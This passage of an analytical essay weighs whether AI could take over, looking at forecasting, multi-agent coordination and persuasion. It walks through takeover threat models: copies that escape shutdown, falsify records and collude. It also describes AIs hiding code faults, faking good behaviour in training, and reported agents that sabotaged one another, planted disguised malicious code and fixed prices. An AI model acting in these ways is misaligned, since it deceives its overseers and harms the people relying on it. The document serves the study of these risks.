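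An AI could also prepare for many futures without predicting which will happen. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost all of them. An organisation with plenty of cheap AI labour could write detailed plans for a hundred possible crises, when a human staff would have time for three. Similarly, a skilled pinball player cannot predict the ball's path several bounces ahead, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it.

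These methods require resources and regular contact with the situation. A pinball player whose flippers stop working can no longer control the ball. Opponents who notice an AI accumulating money and computing power can cut off its access, and speed does not help with an experiment or an election that takes a fixed time. The replies therefore show that an AI could gain an advantage over its human opponents without superhuman foresight, but they do not show that it could overcome determined opposition.

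### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments directly measure one part of strategy. Researchers usually grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Language models were poor forecasters at first. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 did not significantly outperform answering 50 percent to every question in a live tournament. Later, the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of a crowd of 925 people over three months. That comparison used only 31 yes-or-no questions, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

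ForecastBench, a regularly updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with ordinary people and with superforecasters, who have consistently done better than their peers. *Foresight Arena* reports these early results:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Equivalent constant probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 69 percent |
| General public | 0.121 | 65 percent |
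| Best models, with the crowd's forecast | 0.122 | 65 percent |
| Best models, without it | 0.136 | 63 percent |

The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the eventual outcome every time to earn each score. By this measure, superforecasters were only a little ahead of the public. They may have been close to the highest achievable accuracy, or everyone may have been far below it, and the scores don't show which.

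The best models in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, date from 2024. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that work in 2025 narrowed the gap to superforecasters, but did not close it, by training models on prediction-market questions or using more powerful models. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolated the trend linearly and projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as December 2025 to January 2028.

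If AI matched expert forecasters, it could make thousands of forecasts of that quality at little cost, which would matter for the debate. But this would not show that AI could predict events years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether skill at short-term, well-specified questions carries over to vague questions about the distant future.

Testing long-range strategy is slow, because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. Researchers can't avoid the wait by asking a current model to forecast the past decade, because its training data covers what happened. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites evidence that telling a model to ignore that information does not make it forecast like a model that never had it.

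Forecasting also differs from strategy because a forecaster does not have to change the outcome. Someone who correctly gives a rival's product a 70 percent chance of success still has to decide how to respond, and that response, or the rival's reaction to it, may make the forecast wrong.

### Reinforcement learning since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances in deep learning had come from other methods. They also gave a reason to expect this to continue. If a model is rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, any of which might lead to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching a useful reward falls exponentially with the number of actions.

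For example, if each action has a 2 percent chance of ruining the attempt, a model completes a 500-action task about once in 24,000 attempts, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

This part of the essay is out of date, because developers have since used reinforcement learning with great success in mathematics and programming. Modern models start with extensive knowledge from human writing and make fewer fatal mistakes. If the chance of a dead end at each action falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the success rate over 500 actions rises to about 37 percent, so the model has plenty of successes to learn from. Models that can notice and undo their mistakes succeed even more often.

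Another part of Barak and Edelman's argument has held up better. They pointed out that AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try a different move. An AI company can likewise reset software to its starting state as often as it likes, but nobody can restart a price war or an election. Reinforcement learning has succeeded most clearly in work where people or machines can check each result on its own, which is where the essay expected AI to have its advantage.

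The essay also argues that training a model on short tasks does not encourage a long-term goal unless that goal helps with the tasks. GPT-3, for instance, learned to predict the next word in human writing. If its goal had been to predict its own future output well, it could have repeated "blah", since the next word is easy to guess after about ten repetitions. It did not do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

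One LessWrong commenter describes two ways this could fail. In the first, a company trains an AI on how well its code appears to work in the first hour, and the AI learns to hide faults. The company discovers some of them months later and trains the AI not to hide faults, but the AI learns to avoid only the kinds of tampering that people eventually catch. Its planning horizon has grown, though nobody wanted it to. In the second, a model that already has some long-term goal performs well in training so that developers will not change the goal.

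A reply on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* calls the second scenario speculative but plausible and says current predictions about such training are probably very inaccurate. Both scenarios concern an AI's goals rather than how well it plans. An AI could pursue a long-term goal with only average strategic skill, as most people do.

### Long tasks and AI-run businesses

METR's measurements of task length might seem to show AI approaching long-range strategy. By the figures reported earlier, leading models succeed about half the time on tasks that take people about 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long. Reaching that length would take seven doublings, or about two years and four months if the length kept doubling every four months.

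But a task that takes a person a year differs from a plan that takes a year to succeed. The task involves a great deal of work, which an AI may finish in days. The plan may need only a few weeks of thought, followed by long waits while customers, voters or rivals respond. METR's tasks mostly measure how much work a model can do. They show that an AI can keep a project on course through many steps, which every long plan requires, but they include no opponents who change their behaviour to defeat the AI.

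Running a business is a closer test of long-range strategy, because it involves customers, suppliers and competitors, and early mistakes can cause trouble much later. An older model, Claude, failed at everyday commercial judgement when it ran a small shop. Fable 5.2, a newer model, drew up a plausible business plan for Mollick. Neither case tested an AI against capable rivals over several years.

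Simulated contests are easier to repeat. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Allen and McDonald in which language models outperformed human decision-makers in simplified strategy simulations. This counts against the idea that AI is generally bad at strategy. But the simulations had well-defined payoffs, so the players knew exactly what counted as winning. Real rivals can change what they want, break the rules or bring in unexpected allies.

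A direct test of Barak and Edelman's thought experiment would pit companies led by AI against similar companies led by people with the same AI tools. Luck would also affect the results, so the test would need many contests. If the AI-led company won 60 percent of them, researchers would need about 190 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A simulation could run that many in days, but real companies would take years, and newer models would have replaced the AI chief executives before the results came in.

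## Coordination among many AI systems

AI systems that plan no better than people could still outnumber them, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Many arguments about AI takeover assume that these copies would work together. "Working together" can mean several things, some much harder than others.

### Joint work, agreement and collusion

The word "coordination" covers at least three activities:

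| Activity | Situation | Abilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work | Agents share a goal that someone has given them | Dividing the task, tracking progress, checking and combining results |
| Agreement | Agents have different goals but could gain from a deal | Working out what others want, judging their honesty, making promises they can rely on |
| Collusion | Agents act together against human wishes | Finding willing partners, hiding the plan, choosing the moment to act |

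AI agents can be good at one kind of coordination and bad at another, so a team's success at writing software together does not show whether it could collude. The agents' developers supplied the goal and a way to communicate, and nobody tried to stop them. Colluding agents would have to settle on a goal and find a way to communicate by themselves, while people watched.

AI agents that had already decided to collude would benefit from being good at joint work. They might not need any skill at reaching agreement, because agents that want the same thing have little to negotiate.

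### The argument from numbers

Bostrom's takeover scenario relies on an AI with abilities far beyond those of humans. Other writers argue that large numbers of AI systems with ordinary human ability would be enough. The best-known version of this argument is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes.

Karnofsky imagines that a company develops the first human-level AI around 2036. Training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, or 3.2 × 10²¹ per year. The number of calculations used for training would therefore be enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

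The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and they could research ways to run more copies on each one. If people tried to switch off the servers, the copies might persuade or pay human allies to rent other servers. The copies might also falsify a company's records to appear to be doing their jobs. Karnofsky compares them to people planning a revolution, who wait until they can act together rather than make isolated, hopeless attacks.

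One objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AI systems does not protect people if the systems are willing to side with one another. But in the post he assumes this willingness from the start and says little about how the systems would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could email each other. Email would not help an AI work out which other systems it could safely approach.

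The argument also assumes that each copy can do more or less any intellectual task that a remote worker can do, so even its weakest abilities are at human level. The uneven system described at the beginning meets this condition because it is at least competent at everything. The gapped system does not, and all 300 million copies of it would have the same gap.

The estimate of the number of copies is itself open to several objections:

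- **Cost.** In 2021 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ calculations, so 10³⁰ would have cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If prices halved every two and a half to four years, the cost in 2036 would still be roughly $150 billion to $750 billion.
- **Useful work.** A company that suddenly gained a million office workers would have to decide what each should do and who should check it. Some research divides easily into separate pieces, but many products need physical prototypes, trials and official approval. A new drug has typically taken 10 to 15 years to reach the market.
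- **Rivals.** Other countries might have similar systems within six months to two years. A government that feared this could take over the project and assign the copies to weapons, mining or surveillance instead of general research.

The situation described in the last of these objections could also make takeover easier. A government might house its AI in fortified sites with their own power supply, which would give the AI the protection from shutdown that Karnofsky thinks it would need.

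These objections cast more doubt on the figure of 300 million than on the conclusion. A few copies might be enough to begin with, since an AI that escaped its developers' control could rent or hack into computers and copy itself. The argument depends much more on whether the copies would act together.

### Whether coordination would improve gradually

One reason to doubt that AI systems will soon unite against people is that coordination is a separate ability from intelligence and need not develop alongside it. If coordination improves gradually, as it may, people would see larger and larger groups of AI systems acting as a unit and could respond before the harm became extreme. By the time people handed much of their power to AI, the systems might be only modestly better than humans at coordinating. Until then, AI systems with different aims would have reasons to compete, trade and obey the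 law, because fighting uses up resources even for the stronger side.

On this view, copies do not automatically form a single agent. Companies train different models and adapt each one to different uses. Even exact copies could have conflicting interests, just as two equally selfish people with the same character want different things.

The first main reply is that people can notice a danger without stopping it, as the history of climate change shows. The second is that power could shift suddenly even if abilities grow slowly. AI systems that expected people to regain the advantage would have a reason to act while they were ahead.

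Slow improvement can also produce sudden coordination. In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) models agents that meet in pairs, like drivers at a narrow bridge. Each agent either goes or defers. If both go, each loses a point, and if both defer, each gets three. If only one goes, it gets six and the other gets two. Agents with settled roles therefore average four points, while agents without roles average 2.5 when each goes half the time.

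In the model, roles become self-sustaining once the product of four factors exceeds 1. The factors are how long an agent's identity lasts, how well agents process signals, how clearly the signals travel and how strongly conventions guide behaviour. If the product is 0.9, no lasting roles appear, but a 20 percent improvement in any one factor raises it to 1.08, which is enough for lasting roles to form. When agents follow many conventions of different strengths, roles appear one after another, but conventions of similar strength can take hold at almost the same time.

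Puelma Touzel also finds that, before the threshold is reached, patterns in the agents' behaviour show which of these will happen, so whoever runs the platform could have some warning. The model is purely theoretical, and its agents do no more than divide into lasting roles, with some tending to go and others to defer. Still, it undermines the inference that a group will change gradually if each agent in it improves gradually.

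### General ability from many specialists

If uneven systems can cooperate, a group of them might have a much more uniform profile than any member. This is the idea behind patchwork AGI, which *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines as general ability that arises from a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The Google DeepMind researchers think AGI might first appear this way, partly because the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, which gives businesses a reason to use cheaper specialists.

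For example, several agents can produce a financial report together. One plans the work and sends a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results.

The hypothesis depends on several conditions:

- The agents have complementary skills or tools.
- They can communicate through common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent.
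- Deploying agents is cheap and easy enough for a dense network to form.
- Each task can reach a suitable agent, either through a coordinating agent or because agents can find and pay one another.

If every task goes to the agent best at it, a group's ability in each domain equals that of its best agent in that domain. The technical and political specialists compared earlier had z-scores of (3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3). Together they would have (3, 3, 3, 3), which raises the lowest score from 0 to 3 without improving either agent.

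This calculation sets an upper limit. A group gains nothing in a domain where every member is weak, as almost every model was in finance and law on GDPx. Some jobs are also hard to divide among systems. For example, a negotiator discussing a complicated machine may have to understand the machine and judge the other side's intentions at the same time.

A network of AI systems could hire people for narrow or physical tasks it can't do itself. Tomašev and colleagues count such a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided it sets the objectives. A network might become generally capable gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks. People could fail to notice, since no single model's test scores would change. The researchers suggest watching for groups of systems that routinely solve problems in many domains that no member could solve alone.

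### Shared gaps and independent gaps

Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicts over goals than a mixed group of models. But copies share the same gaps in ability, so a group of them lacks the complementary skills that make patchwork AGI possible.

How much it helps to use more agents depends on how their failures are related. Suppose ten agents each have a 20 percent chance of solving a task. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20 percent, and the other nine agents add nothing. If failures are independent on half of the tasks and shared on the other half, the average chance is about 55 percent.

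The gain from independent attempts also depends on recognising the right answer, which a computer can do for a proof. If the ten agents instead choose by majority vote, at least six must be right, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. Variety therefore helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked, where uneven systems are already strong.

Copies of an AI system tend to fail in similar ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their version of the code. In another test, Anthropic told each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures,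 even though they could talk to one another.

This sameness can also overwhelm shared resources. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they adopted the same tactic of sending requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be versions of Claude. It still expects them to resemble one another more than people do.

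Groups of different models can do better. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of 19 models from eight providers on 155 open-ended scientific problems, such as proposing an experiment to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept producing ideas until one made no sense or was too similar to an earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in the physics of solids and liquids but was weaker in nanoscience. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

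The researchers then combined models by sending each question to a suitable one or by letting the top five build on one another's ideas. The combinations scored significantly higher than the individual models in them, but the score counts ideas that another AI judged new and coherent, and nobody tried the ideas out. The models are also old, and some of the combinations also used extra computing power.

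### Two proofs and three teams

The most impressive examples of joint work by AI agents come from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The following table compares their work with two later projects:

| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean code | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | The goal, a platform for sharing work, occasional priorities |
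| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeated | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | 60 statements to prove, definitions, 47 proved lemmas, lead and helper roles |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | An initial blueprint and direction throughout |

The first team nearly failed because its agents coordinated poorly. Anthropic says that in early attempts they made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work.

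According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities, for example by asking for a particular theorem soon. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route after another pointed out a mistake. The agents also benefited greatly from following a published version of a proof from the 1990s.

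In November, Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished proofs. The team used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as the original team.

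The second team was about nine times as fast, but this does not measure the benefit of extra agents, because the team also had a newer model and began with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Its list of 60 statements consisted of the theorem and 59 milestones, so people had already partly divided the problem. The second team did need less help with organisation, because it built its own system for tracking work from general tools, whereas people had designed the first team's system.

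The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents that formalised the classification. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, most for engineering and some for mathematics. The project also revealed a problem in one published argument, which the formal proof avoids by taking another route.

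Formal mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well. Lean checks every proof, so no agent has to trust another's work, and the links between statements show exactly what depends on what. The Fermat teams completed very large projects under these conditions. Mollick's agents, who had a vague goal and no reliable check, were slowed down by their own rules.

### When adding agents helps

Searching for security flaws in software is also easy to divide among agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about ten per million). Independent agents, each assigned to a section of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (about three per million).

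Much of this advantage came from where the agents searched. Roughly half of the team's discoveries were outside the core sections that Anthropic had assigned to the independent agents. Inside those sections, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods together found more than either did alone. The team's agents also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

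The results were much worse when each agent's work depended on everyone else's. In another experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The number of pairs of agents whose work might conflict grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 3,160 among 80. As teams grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the finished game. In teams of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but completed few of them.

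Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged its work. All the games the agents built were bad. Anthropic tried assigning specialised roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. Every agent had poor taste in games, and better organisation could not make up for that.

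Splitting information among agents can also lead to worse decisions. Groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire, then voted between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups using Mythos 5 did so in about 85 percent of 400 trials, and groups using the other models in only 17 to 36 percent, which is worse than chance. People make the same mistake in such experiments because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows and keep quiet about the rest.

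### Agents with conflicting goals

Copies of a model do not necessarily have the same goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, three copies were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down rival programs and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

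Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. In these truces, the agents typically cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. In some cases they held a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent working in the language Rust had looked for a contest that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win.

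Agreement also requires some ability to detect lies. Anthropic tested this ability by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied about matters such as the speed of a route. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

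Anthropic concludes that coordination does not naturally follow from greater intelligence, which fits the view that it is a separate ability. The Mythos models provide some support for this. They often locked the other agents out by force before making peace, and their greater skill at carrying out plans let them escalate faster. However, newer models were generally better at reaching truces, spotting liars and pooling information. If that trend continues, coordination may be one of the weaker abilities that improve quickly.

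All these agents were versions of Claude, so the tests are weak evidence about bargaining between models from different companies. Such models might find it harder to predict one another, but they would also be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best overall if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other, Anthropic's agents adopted the same strategy, all defected together and did badly.

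### Acting together against human wishes

In the pricing game, the closest of Anthropic's experiments to collusion, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same cost and sold it, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Competition in such a market should push prices towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

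Closing private channels may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion between agents that can see one another's actions. But fixing prices served the goal each agent already had and carried little risk. A takeover would require agents to abandon the goals people had given them, or to share some other goal from the start. They would also have to wait for the right moment, because an early attempt by a few of them could alert everyone.

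Secrecy becomes harder as a group grows, at least if its members behave independently. If each agent has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a plan, a group of 1,000 keeps it secret about 37 percent of the time, and a group of 10,000 almost never does. However, copies of the same model are not independent. If none of them would reveal the plan, their number makes no difference. But a developer who catches one copy plotting in a staged test also learns something about the others.

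Running more copies of an AI system also does little to make up for an ability that every copy lacks. A million copies with ordinary strategic skill could write a million plans for taking power, and some of the plans might be brilliant. But the copies would still have to identify a brilliant one, and Barak and Edelman point out that nobody can judge a long-range plan with confidence until someone has carried it out.

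## Persuading people

An AI without robots, factories or an army needs people to act for it. Influencing even one person can be enough to cause harm. According to the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, such influence can be one step in the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or in a loss of control.

Persuasion means influencing people through their own thinking and decisions, in a way they could in principle resist, according to Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. It includes rational persuasion, which gives open reasons, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Bostrom counts social manipulation as a single superpower, but persuading people covers at least four tasks:

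| Task | Example | Abilities needed | Superhuman social skill needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an opinion in one conversation | A voter becomes keener on a rail subsidy | Knowledge of the subject, clear argument | No |
| Moving many people slightly | A campaign gains one percent of the vote | Competent argument, access to millions of people | No |
| Winning one key person to a costly act | An engineer copies a secret model to an outside server | Judging what the person wants and fears, earning loyalty | Probably, if the person is wary and time is short |
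| Being believed because one has usually been right | A minister acts on a warning without checking it | Expertise in the subject of the advice, time to build a record | No |

The uneven system, which is brilliant at technical work and competent with people, could therefore do three of these tasks through knowledge, scale or patience. It might sometimes win over a key person too, since money and long acquaintance can replace charm.

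### An early peak or a lasting gap

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, had written in a 2021 essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, that she thought it plausible that persuasive AI would arrive several years before AI that could plan over long periods. She reasoned that a model can practise persuasion much faster than long-range planning, and that it has skilled human persuaders to imitate. There is also a lot of money in persuasion, since advertisers spent roughly $400 billion online in 2020.

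Barnes did not expect much from short conversations, however. People who easily let strangers change their important decisions would have been easy to exploit, so evolution should have made people resistant. Friends and partners probably influence people much more than advertisements do. A campaign cannot provide every voter with a friend, but an AI company could come close. Barnes calls an AI companion "moderately competent" at persuasion if it has a 50 percent chance of forming an emotional bond with a given user within some months, and then influences the user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic partner would.

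The standard for "highly competent" persuasion is much harder to meet. The user knows from the start that the AI may be lying and can fake videos. There must still be a 50 percent chance that, after talking to the AI, the user will trust it above other sources for the next few days. None of the experiments described below tests either standard.

According to another evolutionary argument, machines should overtake people at mathematics long before persuasion. People who could win allies and mates left more descendants, so evolution has tuned the human mind for persuasion over a very long time, but it did nothing comparable for mathematics. This argument resembles Moravec's about perception and movement and has the same weakness, because a high human standard delays machines for an unknown length of time. Evolution also tuned people for talking face to face in small groups, which is quite unlike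 typing arguments about housing policy to a stranger.

Barak and Edelman doubt that social manipulation will be a great strength of AI. They point out that a large advantage in intelligence helps little in getting a dog to part with a bone or a child with a toy. The dog is a poor comparison because it cannot follow an argument. The child is a better one, but the adult fails because the child wants the toy, and greater eloquence would not change that. The comparison therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI could persuade people to give up something they value, but much less reason to doubt that it could change opinions they hold loosely.

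### Opinions after one conversation

The largest experiment on political persuasion by AI involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. People who talked to the strongest models moved about 9 to 12 points further towards the position the model was defending than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

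Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. In a trial by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in Nature in December 2025, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, and trials during elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding the attempt.

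*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a contrary result. Its experiment assigned some people to talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one of three policy issues and others to watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The persuasive effects were almost exactly the same. This is a fairer comparison with advertising than the fourfold figure, which compares a chatbot in one study with advertisements in others. But the experiment tested only one model, now long out of date, and matching a good advertisement means matching the work of a professional team.

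### AI against debaters and canvassers

A direct contest with skilled people gives better evidence on whether AI persuasion is superhuman. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports one run between October 2025 and May 2026. British adults each discussed one of ten policy positions by text with a partner, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue best.

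| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random British adults | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | Four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
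| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI (six leading models) | – | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

AI was also better at persuading people who initially opposed the position. Of those who talked to an AI, 48 percent ended up supporting the position, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. No individual human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

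The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

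These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Altman's prediction has come true for typed conversations with strangers about policy, because AI beats even expert persuaders in them but is not yet superhuman in many other domains. At human speed, however, the AI only matched very good debaters. Its advantage came from recalling facts and writing quickly, which computers have long been good at, so the results don't refute the evolutionary argument about social skill.

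The contest also shows that a z-score can mislead by making a small lead look large. People differ little in how far they can move a stranger's opinion in a quarter of an hour, and within each group the standard deviation among individual persuaders was only about 0.7 points. The jaggedness index's method would therefore place AI more than six standard deviations above the average elite debater, even though the difference was less than five points on a 100-point scale.

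Human persuaders might do better in other settings. Saying 294 words takes about two minutes at a normal speaking rate, so a spoken conversation would remove most of the AI's advantage in speed. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators, or people the audience already trusts, might be more persuasive.

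### What raises the effect and what it costs in accuracy

The 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows which changes make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the listener, such as age and political views | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power for initial training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
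| For open models, picking the best of at least 12 possible replies with a second model that predicts persuasion | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |

Picking the best reply raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuasive AI therefore doesn't have to be one of the most capable models overall, and a developer's safeguards on its largest models would not stop somebody from building a persuasive AI from a smaller model.

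The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many people fear AI that tailors its arguments to each listener. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike the other study, it found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive either. Both studies used only what a model could learn about someone quickly. Neither tested an assistant that had worked with the same person for years, which would know far more.

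More persuasion usually came with less accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average in the experiment.

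Falsehood itself did not seem to help. When told to make things up, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The likelier explanation is that a model trying to produce as many claims as possible runs out of good ones. David Rand, a senior researcher on both this experiment and the voter trials, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

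Listeners' own judgment offers little protection against inaccurate claims. In the contest with human experts, whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05). A human campaigner who lies risks embarrassment and a damaged reputation. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model does not face the same social and emotional consequences, so it can keep defending a weak or immoral position where a person might give up.

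### From opinions to actions

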